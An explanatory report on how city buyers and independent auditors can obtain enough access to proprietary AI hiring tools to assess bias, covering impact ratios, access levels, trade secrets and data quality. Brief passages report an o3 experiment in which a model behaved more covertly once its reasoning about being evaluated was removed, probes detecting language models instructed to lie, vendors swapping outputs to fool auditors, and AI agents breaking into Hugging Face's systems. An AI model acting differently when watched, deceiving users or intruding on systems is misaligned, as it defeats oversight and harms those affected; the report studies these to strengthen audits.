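# Audit Access to Proprietary AI Systems: How Buyers and Independent Auditors Can Get Enough Disclosure to Assess Bias and Risk

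## What an outside audit of a vendor's AI system involves

An outside audit of an AI system is an examination by people who neither built it nor sell it. Its usual purpose is to find out whether the system treats some groups of people worse than others, or could do harm in other ways. The need is greatest where an organisation uses software it bought to make decisions about people. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of US employers that screen or rank job applicants with algorithms at over 90%, and many of those employers buy from the same few companies. The buyer gets a score or a ranking, but seldom gets the model, its training data or the full results of the seller's tests, because the seller treats these as trade secrets.

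In a hypothetical but not unusual case, a city government is buying a tool to rank job applicants. About 2,000 people apply for its jobs each year. The tool scores each application and recruiters start reading at the top of the list, so they may never read the applications near the bottom.

### The parties, and who counts as independent

The company that develops or sells the tool is the vendor, which some contracts and laws call the supplier or provider. The city is the buyer, which some laws call the deployer. The applicants are the people affected, and they normally have no contract with the vendor and no access to their own scores. A regulator may have the legal power to demand information from the vendor or the buyer. An independent auditor assesses the tool from outside the vendor and has no stake in the result. The buyer, the vendor or a regulator may hire the auditor, or the auditor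 may work uninvited, as journalists and academics do.

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) applies the three conventional types of audit to AI. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own product. In a second-party audit, a customer examines the product or pays someone else to. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body engaged for the purpose examines it, usually against fixed standards. By these definitions, an auditor the city hires to check the vendor is second-party, even if that auditor works independently.

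Other writers classify these auditors differently. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call an auditor "external" if the audited organisation hired the auditor and "third-party" if it did not. Under that definition, the city's auditor of the vendor would be a third party. In Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), an article on a plan by the researcher Deborah Raji, third-party auditors have no contract with the company.

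The label is therefore much less useful than knowing who chose the auditor, who paid, and who could stop publication. Raji and colleagues cite the hiring vendor HireVue, which commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA. They say the company's control over publication led to conflicted reporting of the results. Bommasani and colleagues had better terms when they studied the tools of pymetrics, a vendor that scores applicants on how they play online games. Their data agreement gave pymetrics no power to edit, restrict or veto the research.

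### Bias audits and risk assessments

In a bias audit, the auditor takes a set of decisions, sorts the people concerned into groups, and measures whether outcomes or errors differ between them. New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires such an audit every year.

A risk assessment is broader and more open-ended. The assessor works out what can go wrong, how serious it would be, and what safeguards exist. For the city, the risks might include a vendor update that changes the ranking overnight, a leak of applicants' personal data, a tool that ignores foreign qualifications, and recruiters who stop using their judgement once they see each applicant's score. Canada's federal government has its departments answer a questionnaire with 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation, according to Cen and Alur. Raji and colleagues similarly distinguish an audit, which compares a product with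 clearly stated expectations, from an impact assessment, which is a more open inquiry that organisations mostly carry out on themselves.

A good result in a bias audit does not rule out most of the risks. With enough applicants, a tool that ranked them at random would pass any comparison of selection rates, but it would be worthless. Raji and colleagues cite critics who made a similar complaint about HireVue, that the company's focus on fairness drew attention away from harder matters such as whether the product measures what it should.

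### Four kinds of access

What an auditor can establish depends on what the vendor lets the auditor see. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access:

- With black-box access, the auditor can send inputs to the system and see only its outputs, for instance by submitting made-up applications and noting where they rank.
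- With grey-box access, the auditor also sees some internal information, such as the raw score or probability behind each rank.
- With white-box access, the auditor can examine the model's internals, such as its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the values it computes while processing an input).
- With outside-the-box access, the auditor sees information about how the vendor built the system and how people use it: documentation, code, training data, internal tests, logs and staff.

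Having one of these four kinds of access doesn't guarantee having the others. An auditor who has all the model's weights may still not know where the training data came from, and one who has all the vendor's documents may be unable to run an application through the tool. How much each kind helps depends on the audit question. If its contract lets it keep them, the city also has its own records of who applied and how the tool ranked them, and it doesn't need a grant of access to use them.

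### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The selection rate is the share of a group's members whom the system selects or scores above a cut-off. A ranking has no built-in cut-off, so the auditor has to find out where selection happens in practice, perhaps where recruiters stop reading. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the rates are 0.50 and 0.40, and the women's impact ratio is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80.

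In the United States, a ratio below 0.8 is the customary warning sign. This four-fifths rule comes from 1978 guidelines, under which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, generally regards a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact. The current text of the guidelines is EEOC (2024). The ratio for women in the example is exactly 0.8, and it would be 0.78 if one fewer woman had been selected.

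One applicant should not decide such a matter, and the guidelines allow for that. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. Bommasani and colleagues therefore required two things before they recorded adverse impact: a ratio below 0.8, and a z-statistic of at least 1.96 in size, which chance alone would produce about one time in twenty. The statistic is

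z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

where s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants, and p the selection rate of both groups together. For 39 of 100 women against 50 of 100 men, z is about 1.6 in size, too little to rule out chance. If the city's 2,000 applicants were half men and half women, with the same two rates, it would be about 4.9.

The four-fifths rule is not the legal test of discrimination. Under the guidelines, an employer can defend a procedure that has adverse impact by validating it, which means showing evidence that it measures or predicts what the job requires. The rule's official standing is also in doubt. The EEOC plans to withdraw the guidelines, and its agenda projected final action in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To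 Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review.

Withdrawing the rule would not change Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Private plaintiffs and state agencies could still bring claims over disparate impact, meaning a practice that harms one group more than others and that the employer cannot justify by the needs of the job. The Supreme Court may change that. It is to hear a case on disparate-impact liability that could affect employment law, according to Law360's *Employment Authority*. The impact ratio remains a sound calculation whatever happens to the rule.

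### Error rates, and why fairness measures disagree

Selection rates ignore whether the tool picked the right people. Error rates address that. In hiring, the false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants whom the tool selects, and the false negative rate is the share of qualified applicants whom it rejects. An auditor can compare either rate between groups, and the answer may contradict the impact ratio. Suppose that 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women are qualified, and that the tool makes mistakes equally often for both:

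| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 60 | 40 |
| Qualified and selected | 48 | 32 |
| Unqualified and selected | 8 | 12 |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Selection rate | 56% | 44% |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 86% | 73% |

A vendor could truthfully report that this tool has the same error rates for both groups, and an auditor could truthfully report an impact ratio of 0.44/0.56 = 0.79, below the four-fifths line. Both reports can be correct because a group's selection rate depends on how many of its members are qualified as well as on the error rates. If q is the share of a group that is qualified, its selection rate is q × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − q) × false positive rate. Two groups with the same error rates but different values of q must therefore have different selection rates, unless the tool selects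 qualified and unqualified people equally often, which would make it useless. Raising the women's selection rate to 56% would equalize the selection rates but make the error rates unequal.

So the buyer and the auditor have to choose the measure, and give reasons, before anyone sees results. Unlike selection rates, measures that depend on who was "qualified" require somebody to make that judgement, often from managers' past ratings, which may themselves be biased. The city will also never learn how most of the people it rejected would have done in the job.

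### Trade secrets and why vendors resist

US federal law and EU law define a trade secret as information that people in the field do not generally know or have ready access to, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Source code, model weights and training data can all qualify. Trade secrets are not registered as patents are, so a vendor's "confidential" label is only its own claim until a court tests it. The law protects the holder against people who improperly obtain, use or reveal the information, but not against a competitor who works it out independently, and the protection ends once the information is public. Showing a secret to someone who is bound to keep it does not normally end that protection.

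Vendors have real reasons to be cautious about giving auditors access. The most obvious is the risk of copying, since a model's weights are a file and anyone who copies it has much of the product. Outside access can also expose the controls a company uses against misuse, according to *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a chapter of a report by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency. Vendors of hiring systems also fear that applicants will learn what raises a score.

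An audit can also expose data about people who have never dealt with the client. According to Bommasani and colleagues, pymetrics trained each client's model by comparing the gameplay of at least 50 of that client's current employees with random profiles from its own database. An auditor who opened such a training set would see those profiles too. Separate audits for each of the 156 employers in the pymetrics data would also take up a good deal of the engineers' time.

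Liability is the reason vendors are least likely to give for limiting disclosure. A written finding of bias can become evidence in a lawsuit. National Law Review suggests that employers run their own bias analyses through lawyers because an opponent might otherwise obtain them, and a vendor's lawyers can reason the same way.

Some of these concerns are stronger objections to an audit than others. Concerns about copying, security and privacy justify controlling who gets access and under what conditions, and NTIA accordingly recommends vetting, monitoring and limits on access. The buyer and vendor can negotiate cost. The fear of liability deserves the least sympathy from a buyer, because the city could face a claim over the same tool without ever having seen the finding.

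### Why the vendor's own tests are not enough

A vendor has an interest in good results, and Raji, in the Stanford HAI article, calls companies unreliable sources on how well their own systems work. Even a careful, honest vendor can give the buyer a misleading answer, and the pymetrics study is the best evidence of this.

Researchers from pymetrics had published selection rates for many demographic groups and found no difference that would prompt scrutiny under US law. Bommasani and colleagues found the same when they pooled about 4 million applications from 2018 to 2022. The tools recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. They then analyzed each job separately, as US guidelines do. Of the positions with enough data, 10.6% showed adverse impact on Black applicants after a statistical correction for testing many positions at once, and 17.6%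 did without the correction. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to that 10.6% of positions. If the tools had recommended Black applicants for those positions at the rate of the most-selected group, another 11,513 applications would have advanced.

Pooling hid the problem because a gap in one job can offset an opposite gap in another. The researchers give the example of a tool that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, but still recommends men and women at equal rates overall. Pymetrics had aimed to remove bias from every model, and outside researchers in a study it funded had found that the seven models they inspected had been trained with a constraint against adverse impact. The true extent of the problem may well exceed the new figures, because about 60% of applicants had not reported their race and the analysis excluded jobs with too few applicants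 who had.

Adverse impact in this sense does not prove unlawful discrimination, and the study did not measure whether the games predict performance at work. According to Stanford University's (2026) summary of the work, the researchers do not yet know why the tools are biased, and employers remain responsible for checking the tools they use. A vendor's report of an impact ratio of 0.90 across all its customers would therefore give the city almost no information about its own jobs, applicants and cut-off. The city would have to run its own test for each job, with far less data. The average pymetrics position drew about 2,400 applications, more than the city receives in a year for all its jobs.

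## Deciding how much access the audit question needs

The city needs very little from the vendor to test each job for unequal selection, because an impact ratio depends only on applicants' outcomes and group membership. If the ratio for women in clerical jobs is 0.72, the city will want to know why, but the records used to calculate it may not be enough to explain it, as Bommasani and colleagues found with far more data.

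The auditor should settle the question before asking for access, for example by drafting the sentence the finished report would contain and listing the evidence a sceptical reader would want. The auditor needs ranks, cut-offs and each applicant's sex to report that the tool selects women at 0.72 times the rate of men. Reporting that the tool ranks women lower because it marks down gaps in employment requires a way to change that one feature and see how the score changes, and probably some knowledge of the training data. A claim that the tool never marks anyone down for a foreign qualification is much harder to support, because no set of test applications covers every qualification.

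For each item on the list, the auditor works out who holds it and whether the vendor could have altered it. The city and the auditor need to request at least whatever they cannot supply themselves. Requesting only that also strengthens the city's position, because a vendor can fairly object to handing over model weights for a simple comparison of selection rates, but not to explaining what the tool was built to predict when the audit is meant to examine that.

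Some evidence must come from outside the model. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026), a paper on black-box audits of language models, notes that an auditor must know the true answer to each query to compare error rates between groups. Even with full access to the weights, the city would not know which applicants were qualified or the race of those who declined to give it.

### The case against black-box testing

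In 2021 Google told EU legislators that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, and gave input-output testing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated and argue the reverse. When they wrote in 2024, the publicly known outside audits of leading AI models had relied on black-box access and, at most, limited documentation.

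An auditor with only black-box access can try just a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter, so the audit tends to find the failures that somebody thought to look for. It can prove that a failure exists but cannot rule out others, even after a thousand good results. A system can also pass a simple statistical test for discrimination even though the way it reaches its decisions is biased. If the vendor knows the test in advance, it can adjust the outputs on the test cases and leave the flaw in place. The auditor also cannot separate the model from any filters around it, so a good result may depend on a filter that the vendor could later remove.

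White-box access gives the auditor better ways to search for failures. The model's gradients show how a small change in the input would change the output, which helps the auditor find inputs that make the system fail. Further training on a few examples can bring back harmful abilities that the developer had trained the model not to show. The auditor can also examine what information the model represents internally. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. To show that it doesn't, a black-box auditor can only collect conversations in which it doesn't pander. A white-box auditor would have much stronger evidence if the model's activations did not reveal whether a user was conservative or liberal. The city's auditor could similarly check whether the activations reveal an applicant's sex. Finding that they don't would be stronger evidence of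 fairness than finding that they do would be of bias, because a model can represent something without using it in its decision.

Outside-the-box access helps explain the causes of a problem. If the people who labelled the training data were not representative, the auditor knows which biases to test for. The vendor's internal test results show what it has already checked, and an auditor with both the old and new versions of a model can check whether a fix worked. For a hiring tool, this may well be the most useful kind of access, and it need not involve copying the model. The auditor may learn, for instance, that the tool predicts which applicants past managers would have hired rather than who would do the job well.

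Casper and colleagues conclude that white-box and outside-the-box access are necessary but not sufficient for a rigorous audit, and that auditors should always report what access they had. But their paper surveys techniques and does not measure how much each kind of access improves a particular audit, or whether it helps a comparison of selection rates as much as it helps a search for rare failures.

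Two later works give more specific reasons for looking inside the model. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) tested language models on simulated decisions about loans, court cases, college admissions and medical diagnoses. The black-box test changed the explicit group words in each case, such as "he" to "she", and compared the decisions. For the white-box test, the researchers found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to gender, neutralised any explicit mention of gender in the text, pushed the activations along that direction and recorded how far the decision moved. The white-box test consistently showed that decisions depended substantially on protected characteristics, even where the black-box test suggested little or no bias.

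The likely reason is proxy variables, inputs that correlate with a protected characteristic and can stand in for it. A model that never sees the word "woman" may still respond to a women's college or a typically female occupation. But the result doesn't show that finding proxies requires white-box access. To check their finding, Cyberey and colleagues ran another black-box test that changed the text differently, and it exposed bias that the first had missed. An auditor who knows which proxy to suspect can often test for it from outside. The decisions were also simulated, and pushing the model along an internal direction may not match any change that a real application would cause.

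The other reason is that some models recognise tests. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, reports an experiment on OpenAI's o3 model in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). When the researchers removed the passages in which the model reasoned that it might be under evaluation, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. This required editing the model's reasoning, which ordinary black-box access does not allow. Apollo sells evaluations and has an interest in getting more access, but the experiment is a serious problem for any claim of safety that rests on outputs alone. It is a smaller worry for the city, because the evidence concerns highly capable general-purpose models, and a tool that only scores applications has far less scope to misbehave.

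### What extra access is worth in experiments

An auditor can also improve an audit by sending more queries or using more computing power. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) compared the effects of both with that of access. They used a small neural network, which they call a probe, in place of an auditor. The probe receives what an auditor could see at a given level of access and learns to answer the audit question. The researchers already know the correct answer, so they can score the probe's answer.

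They then vary the three resources. At the lowest level of access, the auditor sees only the system's final output. Higher levels add the raw score or probabilities behind it, then the activations in the model's hidden layers (the stages between input and output), starting with those nearest the output. They measure data by the number of queries, or of recorded exchanges for language models, and compute by the size of the probe. They run every combination 64 times and map which ones give equally good audits, to see whether one resource can replace another. A better method might achieve more with the same resources, so the results are a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve.

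**Fairness gaps.** The first experiment is the closest to the city's problem. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, rewarding some for a large gap between two groups' selection rates and penalising others for one. The probe had to estimate this gap for previously unseen classifiers, using between 4 and 100 queries, half from each group.

For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More access to the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Selection rates of 50% and 40% differ by 0.10, so the gain from queries could determine whether an auditor detects such a gap. More access helps less because a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. The outputs already contain the information, so the auditor mainly needs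 enough of them.

**Swapped responses.** In the second experiment, the vendor cheats by running a different input from the one the auditor submitted and returning that result. In the city's case, an auditor might submit a woman's application and get back the result for a similar application that the tool had selected. The researchers trained another 1,500 small classifiers. To make the swaps hard to spot, they used substitutes that closely resembled the original inputs but got the opposite answer with similar confidence.

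They scored the probe by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen swapped response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUROC does not measure how many false accusations an auditor would make at a particular threshold.

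With only the final yes or no, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50, regardless of the probe's size or number of queries. Both answers are always possible, so the auditor would in effect have to know the model already to recognise a false one. On average, the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the layer nearest the input added 0.05, and the middle layer added almost nothing. The resulting average was only about 0.69, though this includes the smallest probes and datasets. More queries helped up to about 100 per model. The researchers also tried a cruder cheat that substituted the nearest input with the opposite answer, ignoring confidence. The raw score alone then gave near-perfect detection, because the substitutes all scored close to the line between yes and no. How much access an auditor needs therefore depends partly on how carefully the vendor would cheat.

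The third experiment tested whether probes could detect lies in four real language models with between 24 and 72 billion parameters. Users asked whether a statement was true, and the model had a hidden instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More data made up for only some of the missing access. With 3,000 recorded exchanges and no hidden layers, probes reached an AUROC of 0.90. With one hidden layer, they reached 0.92 with 100 exchanges and 0.98 with 3,000. Mistral's model was an exception, because more data could fully make up for its missing layers.

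These good results did not carry over to other kinds of lie. With full access and all the data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training to 0.67 on new kinds. For one new kind, in which the model chose a wrong multiple-choice answer for a user who had stated a harmful purpose, the probes for two models did no better than chance. Extra data often worsened performance on new kinds of lie, and extra access sometimes did too, probably because the probe had learned the peculiarities of its training examples. An auditor who buys or builds a lie detector should not expect it to work on kinds of deception that were not in its training data.

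The experiments support Casper and colleagues on tampering and hidden behaviour, but are evidence against their view on plain fairness gaps. It is uncertain how far the fairness finding applies to a commercial hiring tool. The classifiers had five inputs each, including group membership, whereas a tool that reads a CV has a vast number of possible inputs and may have to infer the group. Goyal and colleagues varied access only to the model's outputs and internal values, not to documents, training data or logs, so their results do not affect the case for outside-the-box access.

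The first experiment also depended on honesty, because the researchers gave the probe each classifier's real responses, which a vendor might not do. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) treats this as a normal risk, assuming the owner may change the model's behaviour to make unfairness harder to detect. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* addresses the problem of trust by relying only on answers to the auditor's own queries, not on anything the company publishes. But the swapping experiment shows that even those answers may be false if they come through an interface the vendor controls.

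The city gets some protection from auditing the ranks its recruiters actually used, because those ranks are the outcomes in question, however the vendor produced them. A vendor could make the tool fairer during an audit, but real applicants would then get the fairer ranks too. A special test account lacks this protection because the vendor could make the tool fairer in that account alone.

### Two scales for describing access and confidence

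A statement that investigators "had access" can be true even when their access was narrow, so it tells a reader almost nothing. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that the only outside investigation was by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

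Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe access by its depth, the information that comes with it and the time allowed. They define three levels:

- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information and at least 20 business days. The auditor can use versions of the model without some of its safety training and can switch filters off. This supports a claim of basic assurance, since the auditor will probably find only obvious weaknesses.
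- AL2 adds grey-box access, such as output probabilities and the ability to train the model further, and a detailed account of the developer's own tests. The auditor can design tests for this particular model, repeat them and make more reliable claims about its abilities and safeguards.
- AL3 adds white-box access, a detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and more time. The auditor can check the developer's reported results and offer what is likely to be the most accurate assessment of risk.

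Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, grade the confidence that an audit justifies. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) look at the company as well as the model:

| Level | Typical access and length | What the auditor can claim | What the audit may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; queries, raw scores, some internal information | No glaring problem in one system, relying heavily on the company's statements | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
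| AAL-2 | Months; grey-box access, internal documents, staff interviews | The company's tests can be reproduced, and it followed its procedures in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Years; white-box access, training data, authority to examine anything | The conclusion is very likely true, and most concealment would have come to light | Extremely sophisticated deception |
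| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, several independent teams, unannounced inspections | The conclusion holds even if a well-resourced company tried to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has yet thought of |

Both scales were written for frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, so the city shouldn't copy them into a contract. Charnock and colleagues designed theirs for tests of dangerous abilities under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks for "appropriate" access without defining it. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, which is out of proportion to a tool that ranks 2,000 applicants a year. They considered the top two levels not yet feasible.

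The city can still adopt the practice of tying each claim to the access behind it. An auditor who spent three weeks submitting test applications can say that those tests found no sign of a problem, but not that the tool is fair. Brundage and colleagues also say that AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits can catch mistakes and carelessness but are unlikely to catch deliberate deception, a limit that applies to any vendor.

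Charnock and colleagues say that different aspects of access do not seem to be substitutable, while Goyal and colleagues conclude that access, data and compute can sometimes replace one another. The two groups disagree less than it first appears, because Charnock and colleagues are mostly thinking of hidden flaws, which an outsider may never trigger. The outputs contain the answer when an auditor is measuring a fairness gap, so more queries can replace inside access. More queries could not replace it against swapped responses, at any number the researchers tried. A vendor's offer of unlimited queries instead of deeper access may therefore be useful or worthless, depending on what the auditor wants to know.

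### Matching the question to the access

The table gives the least access that can answer each kind of question, and what that would mean for the city.

| Audit question | Minimum access | What the city needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the tool select some groups less often? | Real outputs and group data; nothing from inside the model | Its own record of ranks for each job, the point where recruiters stopped reading, and applicants' demographic data |
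| What causes a disparity? | Outside-the-box access, plus black-box tests that change one feature at a time | A list of the tool's inputs, an account of the training data and of what the tool predicts, and a test account |
| Does the tool rely on proxy variables? | Black-box access for proxies the auditor can name, preferably with raw scores; a full list of inputs or white-box access to search for others | Paired applications that differ in one suspected proxy, such as a career break, and the score for each |
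| Can the tool fail unsafely? | Black-box access to a copy with the live settings, plus incident records and internal test results; white-box access for stronger claims about rare failures | Tests with foreign qualifications, unusual layouts and instructions hidden in a CV, and notice of known faults |
| Has someone altered the evidence? | Records outside the vendor's control; without them, raw scores and internal activations | Its own copies of live results to compare with the vendor's answers |

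The city may already have more access than it realises. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI failures, describes an organisation that runs somebody else's model as typically holding the logs, the configuration and the instructions given to the model, but not its weights or training data. The paper calls this grey-box access, a term also used more narrowly for access to raw scores. Whether the city has this access depends on its contract and on where the software runs.

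With those records, the auditor can calculate the ratio of 0.72 before asking the vendor for anything. The auditor would next ask for the list of inputs. If the tool adds up points for a dozen features, that list and the points for each feature are the whole model, and the auditor can see the cause of the disparity almost directly. The vendor may resist giving away its product, but it could show the list under controlled conditions. If the tool is a language model that reads entire CVs, a list of inputs reveals very little. The auditor would then submit pairs of applications with and without a career break, and would need white-box access only if the obvious proxies didn't explain the gap.

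The vendor may refuse even the minimum. Brundage and colleagues recommend that when a company withholds access without adequate justification, auditors should draw an adverse inference, as existing financial audit standards provide. If the vendor refused to disclose the inputs, the city's auditor could still report that women's impact ratio is 0.72. The auditor would list the cause of that ratio as a scope limitation, and note what they asked for and the reason the vendor gave for refusing.

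## Deciding what data to request, and how much

An auditor who wants to know whether the tool selects some groups less often needs many records but doesn't need access to the model. For that kind of question, Goyal and colleagues found that extra queries improved an estimate more than deeper access did. The city has to work out which records the auditor needs, how many, and how to learn which group each applicant belongs to, which is usually the hardest data to get.

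### What the dataset must contain

The auditor needs a row for every application, including those that no recruiter opened.

| Information | In the city's case | What the auditor cannot measure without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The application as the tool received it | Which features drive the scores, and whether the tool had less to go on for some groups |
| Outputs | The score and rank at the time, and whether a recruiter read the application | Selection rates and impact ratios |
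| Real outcomes | Interviews, offers and later performance at work | Error rates, and whether the tool picks people who do the job well |
| Group membership | Sex, race, age and disability, where applicants state them | Any difference between groups |
| Dates | When the application arrived and when the tool scored it | Whether a gap is growing or shrinking |
| System version | The model, settings and cut-off in force on that date | Which tool the results describe, since a fair version can mask an unfair one |

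Each row should also include the job, because pooling jobs hid the problem in the pymetrics data. A code can replace the applicant's name unless the auditor plans to infer race from names.

The city should have most of this data itself, though perhaps only the vendor knows when it updated the model. Data on real outcomes is the scarcest, since the city sees how people perform only if it hires them.

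### How poor data distorts an audit

A vendor or other data holder may offer less than the full dataset, often on privacy grounds. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, simulated audits to find out how much that matters. They built one model to predict who would reoffend within three years, using records of 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia, and another to predict who had public health insurance, using records of 221,702 low-income New York residents. They trained each model on 70% of its records and kept the other 30% (about 7,750 and 66,500 records) for the audit.

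The simulated auditor had to estimate the racial gap in each model's predictions. For parole, the gap was the difference between groups in the share predicted to reoffend. For insurance, it was the average difference between groups in true and false positive rates. Both models had small gaps, so the researchers also created large ones by taking 95% of people with a positive prediction and reassigning them to the disadvantaged group.

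They compared three forms of access, all of which real auditors have had to work with:

- **Aggregate tables.** The auditor gets only counts of right and wrong predictions for each group. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had nothing more in 2021 when it investigated the tax authority's fraud detection algorithm for childcare benefits, yet its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination.
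- **Individual records with the model's outputs.** The news organisation ProPublica obtained such records through a public records request for its 2016 audit of COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending.
- **Individual records without outputs.** The auditor knows what type of model it is and how the developer configured it, trains a copy on 70% of the audit records, and audits the copy on the rest. The French campaign group La Quadrature du Net audited a copy of a welfare fraud model in 2023, using invented profiles.

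Zaccour and colleagues ran each audit on the full data and recorded the 95% interval for the gap. They then degraded the data, repeated the audit many times, and counted how many estimates fell inside that interval. The table gives averages across both datasets, small and large gaps, and three measures of fairness.

| Change to the individual records | Estimates inside the interval, with outputs | Without outputs |
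|---|---|---|
| Audit sample cut to 30% | 68% | 69% |
| Audit sample cut to 3% | 22% | 23% |
| Least important of 18 features removed | 60% | 25% |
| Six least important features removed | 26% | 24% |
| 1% of key values missing for the disadvantaged group | 72% | 25% |
| 20% of key values missing for the disadvantaged group | 6% | 21% |
| Synthetic records instead of real ones | 4–9% | 6–12% |

This is a strict test, because the interval from tens of thousands of records is narrow and an estimate can fall outside it without changing the auditor's conclusion. The researchers therefore also looked for wrong conclusions. When the true gap was 7 percentage points, over 10% of samples of 1,000 records pointed to bias against the wrong group, as did 25% of samples of 500 records. Such reversals were very unlikely when the true gap was large.

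Missing features distort the measured gap only if the auditor has to run the model on the incomplete records. If the dataset already contains the original outputs, deleting other columns doesn't change the gap. When the simulated auditor had to run the model, large gaps shrank towards zero. The estimates became unreliable once the insurance model had lost its two or three weakest features, or the parole model its five to seven weakest. An auditor who has never seen the full list of inputs may not know that anything is missing. The city should therefore ask for the scores its recruiters saw, and should not accept a chance to rerun the model instead.

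Missing values caused a different error. When the researchers removed values only for the disadvantaged group, the audit reported a gap where none existed and slightly understated the gap where it was large. The same could happen in the city's audit if a fault drops the work history from some CV formats and one group uses those formats more.

Training a copy of the model is a weak substitute for having its outputs. In the parole case, the auditor would have needed about 160% more records for 90% of the estimates to fall inside the interval. The method also depends on the vendor describing its model accurately.

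#### Differential privacy and synthetic data

Differential privacy protects people by adding random noise to published figures, so that a table would look almost the same with any one person left out. A number called ε (epsilon) sets the strength of this protection, and a smaller ε gives more privacy but adds more noise. Including or excluding one person can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 1.65 when ε is 0.5.

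In the version that Zaccour and colleagues applied to the aggregate tables, the average error in each count is 1/ε people, or 2 people when ε is 0.5 and 20 when it is 0.05. An error of 20 would shift the selection rate by 2 percentage points for a group of 1,000 women, but by 20 points for a group of 100. In their tests, the noise also did less harm in larger samples. With the full samples and ε at 0.5, every estimate for the main measures fell inside the interval, and even at 0.05 an average of 82% did. With only 1,000 records, ε had to be about 0.5 or more to make wrong conclusions unlikely.

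Noisy tables are therefore a good way to publish selection rates for large groups, if the auditor knows ε and the number of records. An auditor can't use them to look for causes, and the researchers don't regard them as a replacement for individual records.

Synthetic data did much worse. It is made by a program that learns the statistical patterns in real records and generates invented people with similar patterns. The researchers tried four such programs. When the true gap was large, none of the estimates fell inside the interval, and all four programs understated the gap. Data from one of them, PrivBayes, suggested equal treatment regardless of the actual gap. A vendor could offer synthetic applicants in good faith and still lead the auditor to miss serious bias. The city should not accept synthetic data for measuring disparities, though it may help the auditor check that the analysis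 software runs.

These experiments covered yes-or-no predictions and two groups, and the researchers introduced one fault at a time, while real datasets often have several at once. Auditing a ranking tool or more groups would probably require more and better data. The simulated auditor also knew everyone's true outcome and group, which real auditors often don't. According to Zaccour and colleagues, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports could compare only selection rates in one audit because it was refused the true outcomes on privacy grounds.

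### How many applicants are enough

Even complete and accurate records leave some uncertainty, because a slightly different set of people might have applied. A 95% confidence interval shows how much. For an impact ratio R, the usual method works with the logarithm of the ratio and gives

R × exp( ±1.96 × √( (1 − s₁)/(n₁s₁) + (1 − s₂)/(n₂s₂) ) )

where s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants. With selection rates of 0.50 and 0.40, the ratio is 0.80 and the interval depends on the size of the groups:

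| People in each group | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.59 to 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.73 to 0.88 |
| 10,000 | 0.78 to 0.83 |

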